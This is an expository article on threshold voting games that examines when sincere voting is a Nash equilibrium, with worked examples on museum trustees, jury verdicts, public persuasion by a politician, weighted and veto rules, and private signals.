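# Sincere voting as an equilibrium of threshold voting games with public information

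## The voting game and its terms

Committees, juries, company boards and legislatures often decide by a vote in which an option wins only if its votes exceed a number that the rules set beforehand. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people do, treats such a vote as a *threshold voting game*, in which the voters are the players and the ballots they may cast are their moves. To predict which option wins, political economists must first specify how people vote, and they often assume *sincere voting*, which means that each person votes for the option he or she prefers. But a voter who cares about the result may have reason to vote some other way, and in that case a model that assumes sincere voting has the voter acting against his or her own interests.

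### The rules

There are n voters and a set of options. One option is the *status quo*, written s, and the others are *challengers*. All voters vote at the same time, each for exactly one option. N(x) is the number of votes that option x receives, and T is the threshold. If N(x) > T for some challenger x, the outcome is x. If no challenger receives more than T votes, the outcome is s. A vote for the status quo therefore affects the outcome only because it is not a vote for a challenger.

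With a single challenger, T can be any whole number from 0 to n − 1. With several challengers, T + 1 must be more than half of n, since otherwise two of them could both pass.

When there is only one proposal, the ban on abstention matters little. T is a fixed number of votes, so abstaining would have the same effect as voting against. Osborne (2025), in *Models in Political Economy*, analyses a related game in which the option with more votes wins and a tie gives each option an even chance. In that game, abstaining differs from voting against, because a vote against adds to the other option's total.

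Many authors instead specify the minimum number of votes needed to pass a proposal. In *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016), a proposal replaces the status quo if at least k of the n voters approve it, so T = k − 1. In *Public Persuasion in Elections* (2022), a reform passes if its share of the votes exceeds a cutoff, so T is the cutoff times n, rounded down. For a committee of nine voting on one proposal, the usual rules give the following values of T.

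| Rule | Votes needed to pass | T | Votes against that suffice to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote is enough | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Simple majority | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| At least two-thirds | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| More than two-thirds | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Unanimity | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The two versions of the two-thirds rule differ by one vote in a committee of nine only because nine is divisible by three. Both require seven votes in a committee of ten.

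In the basic game, voters care only about the outcome. Voting is free, nobody offers money for votes, and no later decision depends on the tally.

### Sincere, informative and strategic votes

Suppose the nine are trustees of a museum, deciding whether to build a new wing under the "at least two-thirds" rule, so that T = 5. One trustee values the wing at 2 if it draws more visitors and at −1 if it does not, and values leaving the building alone at 0. She puts the chance of more visitors at 40%. Building is then worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 to her, which is more than 0, so her *sincere vote* is for the wing. She thinks the wing probably won't draw more visitors, but a sincere vote only has to follow her preference given what she knows before she considers how the others will vote.

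*The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (2023) defines this behaviour as voting as if one were deciding alone. Kerman, Herings and Karos (2020), in *Persuading Strategic Voters*, describe a sincere voter, roughly, as someone who acts as though his own vote settles the matter. Such a voter imagines having the final say but does not consider what the other voters must have seen for his vote to be decisive. When voters hold different evidence, considering this can change how he votes.

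An *informative vote* follows the voter's private signal, which is evidence only that voter has. It need not be sincere. If the trustee privately reads a discouraging estimate that lowers her probability from 40% to 35%, building is still worth 0.7 − 0.65 = 0.05 to her, so her sincere vote is still in favour, while an informative vote would be against. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* includes a similar case in which every sincere voter chooses the same option regardless of their signal.

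A *strategic vote* is a vote for an option other than the voter's favorite, cast because it leads to a better expected outcome given how the others vote. Suppose the trustees now choose between an east wing, a west wing and no wing, by simple majority (T = 4). One trustee prefers the west wing, then the east wing, then no wing. Of the other eight, four vote for east, three for west and one for no wing. If she votes for west, each design gets four votes and neither passes. If she votes for east, it passes with five votes, and she gets her second choice instead of her last.

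The distinction goes back to the political theorist Robin Farquharson, whose 1958 Oxford thesis became *Theory of voting* (Farquharson, 1969). Brams and Fishburn (2002), in *Voting Procedures*, credit him with pioneering this approach. They illustrate what he called a "sophisticated" strategy with a committee that chooses between a and b, then between the winner and c. A voter who ranks them a, b, c knows the others' preferences and sees that a would lose to c, so she votes for b at the first stage.

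*All voting is strategic* (Buchanan and Yoon, 2006) rejects the distinction because voters choose only ballots, never outcomes. To choose a ballot well, a voter has to forecast what others will do and judge how much better one outcome is than another, as well as rank the outcomes. This seems right about motives, but it is a weaker objection to the definitions above, which compare a voter's ballot with her preference, whatever her reasoning. A voter who has thought hard about the other voters may still vote for the option she likes best.

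### Pivotal voters, equilibrium and dominance

A voter is *pivotal* if changing her vote would change the outcome, given the others' votes. For a single proposal, this happens when exactly T of the other voters vote for it. In the museum's two-thirds vote, a trustee is pivotal if exactly five of her eight colleagues vote for the wing. If the final tally is six in favour, each of those six trustees could have defeated the proposal by switching her vote. If it is five, each of the four opponents could have passed it by switching. On any other tally, no trustee is pivotal.

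A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of votes in which no voter can gain by changing only their own vote. Suppose six trustees want the wing and vote for it, while the other three oppose it and vote against. A supporter who switched would defeat a project she wants. An opponent who switched would raise the total from six to seven without changing the outcome. The nine votes are therefore an equilibrium. An equilibrium requires only that switching not help the voter. As Osborne notes, switching need not hurt either, and in voting games it very often makes no difference.

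When voters have private signals, each voter's plan specifies how to vote after each signal they might receive. The plans form a *Bayes–Nash equilibrium* if, after every signal, no voter expects to gain by departing from their plan while the others follow theirs.

A vote is *weakly dominated* if some other vote is never worse for the voter and is better for at least one combination of the others' votes. A trustee who wants the wing but votes against it casts such a vote, because she defeats the wing if exactly five colleagues support it and otherwise has no effect. A Nash equilibrium can contain such votes. According to Osborne, this is because the equilibrium concept takes everyone else's vote as certain, and so ignores the risk that a colleague might vote differently and make the dominated vote decisive.

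### Two things that can be public

Information is *public* when all voters have it and know that all have it. In a vote, this can apply to the evidence about the decision, such as a forecast of visitor numbers, or to the voters' preferences, such as which trustees want which wing. Either can be public while the other is private. In *Public Persuasion in Elections*, the voters all see the same signals about a reform, but each voter's own leaning is private. In the classic jury setting, each juror has private evidence, but all the jurors want the correct verdict.

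Making the evidence public generally helps sincere voting. Kerman and colleagues give an example in which a committee of three votes on a ban on cars, which needs two votes to pass (T = 1). Each member thinks there is a 30% chance that the ban is beneficial and will support it if that chance reaches 50%. The government, which wants the ban either way, commissions a study and publishes the result. The study is certain to be favourable if the ban is beneficial and has a 3/7 chance of being favourable if it is harmful. The probability of a favourable result is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and the ban is beneficial in half of those cases. A favourable result thus raises the members' belief to exactly 50%. All three then vote for the ban, since the example assumes they support it when indifferent, and no single member could change the outcome by switching.

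Alonso and Câmara allow voters' preferences to differ, but the analysis stays simple because the evidence is public. No voter has private information about the facts, so a voter would learn nothing new about the proposal from being pivotal. Alonso and Câmara therefore ignore whether a voter is pivotal.

When evidence is private, sincere voting may not be an equilibrium, even if all the voters want the same thing. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) examined the old claim that majorities pick the better of two options more reliably than individuals do. Most proofs had assumed sincere voting, but in the paper's model, sincere voting by everyone was not a Nash equilibrium. One remedy is to make the evidence public before the deciding vote. In *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (2025), voters whose choice depends on the facts follow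 their private signals in a first round. The tally shows everyone how the signals were distributed, but not who received which. First-round voting of this kind, followed by sincere voting in the second round, forms an equilibrium.

Public knowledge of preferences can give voters a reason to vote insincerely. When the evidence is public and a single proposal faces the status quo, a trustee does not need to know what her colleagues want, because a sincere vote is never worse for her than the alternative. When there are two designs for the wing, knowing her colleagues' preferences may persuade her to abandon her favourite. *Theory of Strategic Voting* (Myatt, 2007) studies two challengers facing a status quo that their supporters dislike, and notes that earlier results in which voters coordinate fully on one challenger depend critically on an assumption of common knowledge. A claim that sincere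 voting is an equilibrium "under public information" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which information is public.

### What the claim means

Sincere voting is an equilibrium if each voter's sincere vote is a best reply when all the others vote sincerely. Kerman and colleagues impose this condition on their model. A purely sincere voter ignores the others and so never checks the condition, but the modeller can check whether that voter would have done better by voting differently.

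Modellers want voting to be sincere because the outcome then follows directly from preferences. They need only count the voters who prefer challenger x to every other option and compare the count with T, so they can concentrate on what happens before the vote. In a typical example, *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency* (2023), players first promise one another payments that depend on the result, then vote on two options. The paper assumes sincere voting at the second stage because, with complete information, it is a Nash equilibrium in which no one casts a dominated vote. Alonso and Câmara use the same counting rule to reduce an electorate to the set of beliefs at which at least k voters would approve.

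Even when sincere voting is an equilibrium, there may be others, including some in which everyone votes for an option that everyone dislikes. A sincere vote also need not be a voter's only best reply. If eight of the nine trustees vote for the wing when six votes are enough, any one of them could switch their vote without changing the result.

An equilibrium can also leave every voter worse off than no vote at all. Alonso and Câmara give an example with three voters, three equally likely states of the world and simple majority rule (T = 1). A new policy gives each voter a payoff of 1.1 in one state, which is different for each voter, and −1 in the other two. The status quo gives everyone 0. Without further evidence, the policy is worth (1.1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.3 to each voter, and all three reject it. A politician who wants it adopted then runs a public test that rules out one of the two states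 that did not occur. Two of the voters now have an even chance of gaining, so the policy is worth 0.05 to them and they vote for it. Neither can gain by switching, and the third cannot change the outcome, so these sincere votes are an equilibrium. The same happens whichever state the test rules out, so the policy always passes, and each voter's expected payoff before the test is −0.3.

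## Two options: why a sincere vote is never worse

When a single proposal, x, faces the status quo, s, a voter has two possible ballots and the vote has two possible outcomes. She can therefore compare her ballots case by case, without predicting how others will vote.

### The proof

Let y be the number of yes votes among the other n − 1 voters. The proposal passes if the total number of yes votes exceeds T, so there are three cases.

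| Yes votes among the others | Outcome if she votes yes | Outcome if she votes no |
|---|---|---|
| y < T | s | s |
| y = T | x | s |
| y > T | x | x |

If y differs from T, her ballot makes no difference. If y equals T, she chooses the outcome, and a sincere vote gives her the one she prefers. This second case can always arise, because both T and y range from 0 to n − 1. Her sincere vote therefore weakly dominates the other one, meaning that it is never worse and is sometimes better.

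A sincere vote is never worse than any other, whatever the others do, so it is a best reply when they vote sincerely. Sincere voting by everyone is therefore a Nash equilibrium. The argument holds for any value of T and any number of voters who favour the proposal, even if the others vote strategically or at random.

Osborne proves the same result for the game in which the option with more votes wins and a tie gives each option an even chance. Switching from one option to the other can change the winner whenever the others' votes are level or one apart, so there are more cases to check, but an insincere vote is not better in any of them.

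No group of voters can depart from sincere voting in a way that makes every member better off, which is also more than a Nash equilibrium requires. Suppose sincere voting defeats the proposal. To pass it, at least one member of the group would have to switch from no to yes, and that member does not prefer the proposal. The same reasoning applies in reverse if sincere voting passes it.

### What the result leaves open

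A weakly dominant vote often does no better than the alternative. In the museum's two-thirds vote (T = 5), a trustee's eight colleagues can vote in 2⁸ = 256 ways. She is pivotal only in the 56 where exactly five of them vote yes. In the other 200, both of her ballots are best replies. Under a unanimity rule, she is pivotal in only one of the 256.

Her incentive to vote sincerely also depends on how likely she thinks she is to be pivotal. If she expects to gain v from the proposal's passing, a yes vote is worth Pr(y = T) × v more to her than a no vote. A lower probability shrinks this difference but can't reverse its sign. The trustee who valued the new wing at 0.2 might expect each colleague to vote yes with probability one half, independently of the rest. Her chance of being pivotal is then 56/256, or about 0.22, and her sincere vote is worth about 0.044. If she expects each colleague to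 vote yes with probability 0.9, her chance of being pivotal falls to about 0.033 and the value of her sincere vote to less than 0.007.

A voter who has no chance of changing the outcome has no incentive to vote sincerely, so insincere votes can survive in a Nash equilibrium. Osborne shows that if nobody casts a weakly dominated vote, every voter with a preference votes for their favourite. He gives this as the reason most models of costless voting between two options exclude weakly dominated votes.

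A voter who is indifferent between the proposal and the status quo has no sincere vote in the usual sense. Either ballot is a best reply whatever the others do, so neither dominates the other, but her vote can still decide the result. Suppose five trustees want the wing, two are indifferent and two oppose it. The wing needs six votes, so it passes if either indifferent trustee votes yes and fails if both vote no. Both results can occur in an equilibrium without dominated votes. In general, the preferences of the other voters settle the outcome only if the supporters alone exceed T, or if the supporters and the indifferent voters together do not. Otherwise the modeller must make an assumption about how indifferent people vote.

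Some rules let voters report that they are indifferent. *Anonymous, non-manipulable, binary social choice* (Basile, 2020) describes all the two-option rules that treat voters alike and never reward a false report. Under these rules, the number of yes votes needed can depend on how many voters report a preference. When one more voter does so, the requirement can stay the same or rise by one. If it fell, a vote against the proposal could cause it to pass, and if it rose by two, a vote in favour could cause it to fail. With n voters, there are two choices at each of n steps and two for the outcome when everyone is indifferent, which gives 2ⁿ⁺¹ rules in total. They include a fixed threshold that treats indifferent voters as opponents and a majority of those who have a preference.

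### Public evidence about the proposal

So far each voter has simply preferred one outcome. More often, what a proposal is worth depends on facts that nobody knows for certain. In the model of Alonso and Câmara, the facts are a state θ, and voter i's net payoff from the proposal in that state is δᵢ(θ). All voters start with the same probabilities p(θ), known as a *common prior*. They then see the same message m, and they know the probability π(m | θ) with which each state produces it. Bayes' rule gives every voter the same updated belief, or *posterior*:

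q(θ) = p(θ) π(m | θ) / Σ p(θ′) π(m | θ′),

where the sum runs over all states θ′. Voter i votes yes if the expected net payoff, Σ q(θ) δᵢ(θ), is at least zero. The voters share a belief but can still vote differently, because their payoffs differ.

The table of cases still applies, but a vote matters only when y = T, so a careful voter should value the proposal on the assumption that y = T. The advantage of voting yes is Pr(y = T) × E[δᵢ | y = T], where the second factor is her expected net payoff given that she is pivotal. When the evidence is public, the second factor equals her ordinary expected payoff, because her colleagues' votes depend only on a message she has also seen and on their own preferences, which tell her nothing more about the facts. If her colleagues had private signals, a count of exactly T could be evidence about the facts and might reverse her judgement. Kerman and colleagues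 find that when a sender chooses private messages to suit his own ends, sincere voting is not in any recipient's best interest.

This argument also works when voters' preferences are private. *Publicly Persuading Voters* (Sun, Schram and Sloof, 2024), the later version of *Public Persuasion in Elections*, studies a reform of unknown quality k. Each voter has a private standard vᵢ and receives k − vᵢ if the reform passes. After the public messages, all voters expect the same quality, and supporting the reform is weakly dominant for voter i if that expected quality is at least vᵢ.

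This depends on her caring only about her own payoff. In the same model, a sender who cares about the voters' welfare cannot observe their standards and has to infer them from the standard of the voter whose choice decides the result. A voter who cared about her colleagues' welfare would face a similar problem. Their private preferences would be a kind of private evidence for her, because she would learn something about how much the reform benefits them from the fact that exactly T of them support it.

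The proof does not need a common prior. Suppose two trustees read the same forecast, and one puts the chance of more visitors at 40% while the other puts it at 25%. Both have the payoffs from the museum example, so the first expects 0.2, as before, and votes yes. The second expects 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25 and votes no. Given what each believes, neither could do better by voting the other way. The proof requires only that they do not treat each other's votes as evidence. If the first trustee suspected that her colleague was pessimistic because of something he had read elsewhere, his vote would be evidence for her, as it is when voters have private signals.

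### Weighted votes and vetoes

In many bodies, the outcome depends on more than the number of voters who say yes. Shareholders have as many votes as shares, and some international organisations require several majorities at once. *Simultaneous and Sequential Voting under General Decision Rules* (Bolle, 2017) covers such cases by listing the *winning coalitions*, the sets of voters whose yes votes are enough to pass the proposal. The main condition is that a winning coalition stays winning when another voter joins it.

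That condition is enough to extend the proof. Let S be the set of other voters who vote yes. S wins with or without her, loses with or without her, or wins only with her. In the first two cases her ballot does not matter, and in the third she chooses the outcome. The condition rules out the only other case, in which S would win without her but lose if she joined.

Bolle gives an example with four countries that have voting weights of 2, 4, 1 and 5 and populations of 40, 20, 50 and 10. A proposal needs a total weight of at least 6 and a total population of at least 60. The smallest winning coalitions are countries 1 and 2 together and countries 3 and 4 together. Country 1 is pivotal if country 2 votes yes and countries 3 and 4 do not both vote yes. This happens in three of the eight ways the others can vote. A sincere vote by country 1 is better in those three and no worse in the other five.

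The same result holds for rules with vetoes. Leaving abstention aside, a resolution of substance in the United Nations Security Council needs nine of the fifteen votes, including those of all five permanent members. A permanent member is pivotal if the other four permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members vote yes. An elected member is pivotal if all five permanent members and exactly three of the other elected members vote yes. The two kinds of member have very different power, but neither has a reason to vote insincerely. Under some weighted rules, a member is never pivotal, so a sincere vote and an insincere vote lead to the same outcome for that member.

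The proof therefore requires two possible outcomes, a rule under which an extra yes vote never hurts the proposal, and payoffs that depend only on the outcome. A cost or bribe attached to a particular vote violates the last condition, because the vote then affects the voter's payoff even when it doesn't change the outcome.

A quorum can cause a different problem if voters are allowed to stay away. Suppose a proposal passes if at least five people vote and more of them vote yes than no. If four supporters vote, an opponent who votes no completes the quorum, and the proposal passes by four votes to one. She would have defeated it by staying at home. Her sincere vote is still never worse than voting yes, but staying away can be better than either.

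### How a politician can exploit sincere voters

Alonso and Câmara use sincere voting to study a politician who wants a proposal to pass whatever the facts are, and who decides what test to run before the vote. In addition to Nash equilibrium, they impose a selection rule that a voter who strictly prefers one option, given the public evidence, votes for it. Indifferent voters choose the proposal. The selection rule excludes dominated votes, and therefore equilibria such as one in which everybody rejects the proposal regardless of its merits.

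The politician's problem has no solution without an assumption like the one about indifferent voters. In the car-ban example from the previous section, the best test raised the members' belief to exactly 50%, the level at which they were willing to vote yes. If indifferent members voted no, the belief would have to be above 50% for the ban to pass. Any test that achieved this could be improved by bringing the belief closer to 50%, which would let the ban pass slightly more often, so there would be no best test.

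In the earlier three-voter example, each voter gains 1.1 in one state and loses 1 in the other two. All three behave sensibly, but the politician still gets her policy passed every time by using a test that rules out only one state. The result always leaves two voters in favor and the third certain to lose. Under full disclosure the policy would fail, because in every state two voters lose and would reject it.

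With probability 2/3, the message puts a given voter in the winning pair, and her expected payoff is 0.05. With probability 1/3, it leaves her out, and she loses 1. Her overall expected payoff is (2/3) × 0.05 − (1/3) × 1 = −0.3. The messages that persuade her to vote yes benefit her slightly on average, and her net loss comes from the message that persuades the other two voters.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that no group can improve on sincere voting, because once a message is public, any group that blocks the policy must include someone who expects to gain from it. Before the message, all three voters would be better off if they promised to reject the policy whatever the message, since each would then receive 0. But after any message, two of them would want to break that promise. They cannot avoid the harm because they have no way to bind themselves before they see the message.

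The politician has an equivalent problem if she cannot commit to publishing what she finds. Du, Li and Xu (2026), in *Going Public*, consider a chairperson who chooses a test openly but sees the result alone, and may then tell the members anything. If she talks to them one by one, she will give each member whatever message is most likely to win his vote, so he learns nothing from it except that she is making the proposal. A public message can sometimes be credible where private ones are not. When payoffs are linear in the state, speaking publicly can help her only if two members are "conflicting allies", who each share some interests with her but conflict with each other. By siding openly with one of them, chosen at random, she can win his trust. Du and colleagues assume that each member has a small chance of voting at random, so everyone has some chance of being pivotal and the value of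 a sincere vote never falls to zero.

### Why voters may prefer a higher threshold

In the three-voter example, a unanimity rule would protect everyone. The three payoffs add up to 1.1 − 1 − 1 = −0.9 in every state, so whatever the voters believe, their expected payoffs also add up to −0.9. At least one voter therefore expects to lose and votes against the policy, so it never passes.

The general result is similar. Alonso and Câmara compare the politician's best test with no test. Under unanimity, no voter is worse off with the test. Under any lower threshold, at most T voters are strictly better off, so at least n − T gain nothing or lose. If more than T voters expected a strict gain, the politician could make the test less informative and still pass the proposal more often.

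A higher threshold can block bad proposals and also force the politician to provide better evidence. This happens in a variant of the car-ban example, where the ban still has a 30% chance of being beneficial, but the three members now need to be 50%, 60% and 75% confident of that to support it. Each member loses 1 if the ban is harmful, so their gains if it is beneficial must be 1, 2/3 and 1/3 respectively. The government chooses a study that is always favourable if the ban is beneficial, and favourable as often as possible if the ban is harmful.

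| T | Belief needed to pass | Chance that a harmful ban passes | Payoff, 50% member | Payoff, 60% member | Payoff, 75% member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.3 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

The third column gives the chances before the study. A beneficial ban passes under all three thresholds, so raising T only blocks harmful bans. Every member therefore prefers unanimity, even the one who would vote for a ban on weaker evidence than the others need.

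Alonso and Câmara prove that this holds whenever the voters rank the states in the same order and would agree on the decision if they knew the state. If they share only the ranking, each voter has a preferred threshold and likes other thresholds less the further they are from it. A majority still weakly prefers any higher threshold to simple majority, provided that the proposal would have failed under simple majority without a test.

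Even this can fail when voters don't share a ranking. Alonso and Câmara's *On-Line Appendix* describes five voters who agree on which state justifies the proposal but not on which of the other two is worse. Three of the five strictly prefer simple majority (T = 2) to a four-vote rule (T = 3). Under the four-vote rule, the politician chooses a different test. When the proposal passes under that test, two of the three are indifferent and the third would rather reject it.

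In principle, the voters could do even better by refusing to pass any proposal that the politician had not fully tested, and deciding on the rest by simple majority. Alonso and Câmara doubt that voters could keep to this rule. If a test were very informative but incomplete, a majority might want to pass the proposal anyway. The minority would find it hard to prove in court that the evidence fell short, whereas a voting threshold is easier to write into a contract.

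The case for a higher threshold also depends on who provides the evidence. Sun and colleagues find that a sender who cares about the voters' welfare favours the reform more when the threshold is higher. Raising the threshold makes the deciding voter harder to please relative to the rest, so when that voter is just willing to accept the reform, the others tend to be keener on it. This effect is absent from Alonso and Câmara's model, in which the politician knows every voter's preferences.

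Committee members may also be able to investigate for themselves. Akkar (2025), in *Optimally Dictatorial Committees*, notes that Persico (2004) studied committees with no outside source of evidence and found that large majority requirements were often a mistake because they discouraged members from gathering information. Akkar adds a lobbyist who publishes evidence, after which members can pay to learn more in private. The best arrangement is to let the most demanding member decide alone. Under this rule, the lobbyist provides enough evidence that this member has no reason to investigate further. A good policy always passes, and no other voting rule makes a bad one less likely to pass.

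## Private evidence: why sincere voting can fail

Committee members who investigate for themselves have different evidence when they vote. A member is still pivotal only when exactly T colleagues vote yes, but she can now infer something about their evidence from that count. Sincere voting failed in the model of Austen-Smith and Banks because a sincere voter uses only her own signal and ignores what the others must have seen for her vote to be decisive.

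### Three jurors

Three jurors must decide whether to convict. They all want the correct verdict and think the two possible mistakes are equally bad, so each wants to convict if guilt is more likely than not. The initial probability of guilt is 1/2. Each juror then receives a private signal, "guilty" or "innocent", which is correct with probability 0.7. The signals are independent given the truth. A "guilty" signal raises the probability of guilt to 0.7 and an "innocent" signal lowers it to 0.3, so a juror deciding alone would follow her signal, which makes sincere voting the same as informative voting here.

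Suppose first that conviction requires all three votes (T = 2). A juror has seen "innocent" and expects the other two to vote sincerely. Her vote matters only if both of them vote to convict, which means both saw "guilty". Two "guilty" signals and her own "innocent" one occur with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 if the defendant is guilty and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 if not. The probability of guilt when her vote matters is therefore 0.147/0.21 = 0.7, so she should vote to convict rather than vote sincerely to acquit.

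After an "innocent" signal, a juror is pivotal with probability 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Voting to convict raises the chance of a correct verdict by 0.21 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.084, from 0.7 to 0.784, so sincere voting is not an equilibrium.

Under simple majority (T = 1), the same juror is pivotal when the other two disagree. Their signals cancel out, so her own signal leaves the probability of guilt at 0.3, and she is right to acquit. By the same reasoning, a juror who saw "guilty" would put the probability at 0.7 and convict, so sincere voting is an equilibrium.

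If the court publishes all three signals, sincere voting is an equilibrium at either threshold. After two "guilty" signals and one "innocent", every juror puts the probability of guilt at 0.7 and votes to convict. Under unanimity each juror is pivotal, but she learns nothing from this because she has already seen all the signals. The threshold no longer affects the verdict, because the jurors always agree.

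The table compares these cases with two equilibria that do exist under unanimity when the signals are private.

| Signals | T | How the jurors vote | Equilibrium? | Chance of convicting the guilty | Chance of convicting the innocent | Chance of a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1 or 2 | Sincerely | Yes | 78.4% | 21.6% | 78.4% |
| Private | 1 | Sincerely | Yes | 78.4% | 21.6% | 78.4% |
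| Private | 2 | Sincerely | No | 34.3% | 2.7% | 65.8% |
| Private | 2 | One always convicts, two follow their signals | Yes | 49.0% | 9.0% | 70.0% |
| Private | 2 | All convict after "guilty", and 31% of the time after "innocent" | Yes | 50.1% | 14.1% | 68.0% |

Under unanimity, three sincere jurors are right less often than one juror alone. Strategic voting improves accuracy but makes the jurors more likely to convict an innocent defendant, the error that a unanimity rule is usually meant to prevent. Kawamura and Vlaseros (2024) note in *Efficient equilibria in common interest voting games* that when all jurors use the same randomised plan, as in the last row, a larger jury may convict the innocent more often. In the most accurate equilibria, a fixed number of jurors follow their signals and the others always vote to convict. Once the jury is large enough for this, adding jurors does not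 change the error rates.

### When the threshold suits the evidence

The unanimity rule causes trouble because it requires three "guilty" signals when two would convince the jurors. Laslier and Weibull (2006), in *Commitee decisions*, turn this into a general condition. Let q₁ be the chance of a "guilty" signal if the defendant is guilty, and q₀ the chance of an "innocent" signal if not. Member i starts with a probability μᵢ of guilt, loses αᵢ if the committee acquits a guilty defendant and loses βᵢ if it convicts an innocent one. Her readiness to convict before seeing any signal is

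γᵢ = αᵢμᵢ / (βᵢ(1 − μᵢ)),

which equals 1 for each of the three jurors above. Now define

A(k) = ((1 − q₀)/q₁)ᵏ × (q₀/(1 − q₁))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

This is how many times likelier k "guilty" and n − k "innocent" signals are if the defendant is innocent than if he is guilty. A member who saw all the signals would want to convict if γᵢ were at least A(k). Laslier and Weibull assume that each member would follow her own signal if deciding alone. They show that sincere voting is then an equilibrium if and only if, for every member,

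A(T + 1) ≤ γᵢ ≤ A(T).

The condition requires that T + 1 "guilty" signals be enough to convince each member, and that T signals be no more than enough. In the jury example, A(1) = 7/3, A(2) = 3/7 and A(3) is about 0.08. With γ = 1, the condition holds for T = 1 and fails for T = 2.

Unanimity suits jurors who want stronger proof. Suppose they think convicting an innocent defendant is five times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so that γ = 0.2 and they require a probability of guilt above 83% to convict. Following their signals is now an equilibrium under unanimity, since three "guilty" signals put the probability at 93%, while two out of three put it at only 70%. This voting is informative but not sincere, because one "guilty" signal alone also gives only 70%, so a juror deciding alone would always acquit. Sincere voting by all three is also an equilibrium, since no single juror can bring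 about a conviction, but then the jury never convicts.

When members have identical preferences and beliefs, Laslier and Weibull's condition also identifies the best threshold for a committee that follows its signals, as Austen-Smith and Banks first proved. When members differ, sincere voting can fail even at the best threshold. Laslier and Weibull give an example with three members, signals with q₀ = 0.8 and q₁ = 0.7, and even prior odds. Two members think convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty are equally bad, while the third, a "hawk", thinks acquitting the guilty is 2.05 times as bad. Simple majority is the best rule for this committee. If the hawk sees "innocent" and the other two see different signals from each other, there are two "innocent" signals and one "guilty" signal. This combination is about 2.03 times as likely if the defendant is innocent, which is slightly less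 than 2.05, so she votes to convict.

To check the condition, a member needs to know only her own preferences and that the others will follow their signals, whatever their reasons.

Simple majority can also become unsuitable as a committee grows. With the same signals and members who all have γ = 1, sincere voting is an equilibrium in committees of three, five and seven but not nine. Suppose that in a committee of nine a member has seen "innocent" and the other eight split evenly. Four "guilty" and five "innocent" signals put guilt at about 53%, because an "innocent" signal is weaker evidence than a "guilty" one when 30% of the signals about a guilty defendant are wrong, compared with 20% for an innocent one. Laslier and Weibull prove that if q₀ and q₁ differ at all, sincere voting stops being an equilibrium under simple majority once the committee is large enough.

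A different threshold can solve this. With q₀ = 0.8 and q₁ = 0.7, the best required share of votes approaches 44% as the committee grows, however the members weigh the two mistakes. The members must still be fairly similar. For these signals, A(T) is always 9.3 times A(T + 1), so no member's γ can be more than 9.3 times another's.

### A public report beside the private signals

Real committees often have both kinds of evidence, such as an expert report that everyone reads and members' own impressions. Suppose the three jurors decide by simple majority and keep their 70% signals, but also read a public report that is correct with probability 0.8. A juror deciding alone should follow the report even when their own signal contradicts it, so sincere jurors all vote with the report. This is an equilibrium because no juror is pivotal, but the private signals have no effect on the decision.

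Kawamura and Vlaseros (2013), in *Expert Information and Majority Decisions*, study committees in which the public signal is more accurate than each private one. They find another equilibrium in which all members use the same strategy. When the two signals disagree, each member follows the private one with some probability and the public one otherwise. They also show that this equilibrium does better than always following the public signal, and that it is no longer an equilibrium for every member to follow their private signal. The table shows these results for the three jurors, along with an equilibrium in which the jurors use different strategies.

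| How the jurors vote | Equilibrium? | Chance of a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All follow their private signals | No | 78.4% |
| All follow the report (sincere voting) | Yes | 80.0% |
| When signal and report disagree, each follows the signal 55% of the time | Yes | 80.8% |
| One always follows the report, two follow their signals | Yes | 82.6% |
| Sincere voting after the court publishes every signal | Yes | 84.7% |

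The 2024 paper by Kawamura and Vlaseros shows how many members should follow the report. If the report is correct with probability π and each private signal with probability q, the report is worth

g = ln(π/(1 − π)) / ln(q/(1 − q))

private signals. For the jurors, g is about 1.64. Under simple majority, the number of members who always follow the report in the most accurate equilibrium is g rounded down, in this case one. If the report is weaker than a private signal, g is below 1 and nobody follows it blindly. Sincere members then follow their own signals, which is also the most accurate equilibrium.

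Under simple majority with equally accurate signals, sincere voting is thus an equilibrium whether the report is weak or strong. The report's strength does affect how much evidence the verdict reflects, because a slightly better report can make every sincere member switch from following their own signal to ignoring it.

A supermajority rule already favours the status quo. Kawamura and Vlaseros treat unanimity in a committee of n as simple majority with n − 1 additional members who always vote for the status quo, so in a jury of nine, acquittal starts with eight extra votes. If the report indicates innocence, those votes give acquittal far more weight than the 1.64 that the report warrants. In the most accurate equilibrium, six jurors offset this by always voting to convict, and the other three follow their signals. If the report indicates guilt, all nine vote to convict.

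### Private messages from an interested party

Private evidence can also come from someone who wants a particular result. In Kerman and colleagues' car-ban example, two of three members must approve the ban. The government's best published study gets it passed with probability 60%, compared with 30% for a study that reveals the truth.

If each member instead received a separate private study of the same quality, the ban would pass with probability 58%, slightly less than with the published study. The government can do better by coordinating its messages. If the ban is beneficial, it sends all three members a favourable message. If the ban is harmful, it sends favourable messages to exactly two randomly chosen members with probability 9/14, and to nobody otherwise. Each member then receives a favourable message about a harmful ban with probability 2/3 × 9/14 = 3/7, the same as under the published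 study. A favourable message therefore raises her belief that the ban is beneficial to exactly 50%, which is enough for a sincere yes vote. The ban passes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 9/14 = 75%.

The government gains because it no longer wastes a favourable message on a third member when two votes are enough. But this makes sincere voting a mistake. All three members vote yes when the ban is beneficial, so nobody is pivotal, but when it is harmful and passes, only two vote yes and both are pivotal. A member with a favourable message can therefore change the result only if the ban is harmful, so she should vote no. This is an example of the *swing voter's curse*, in which a partly informed voter is pivotal only when she ought to vote against the option she thinks best.

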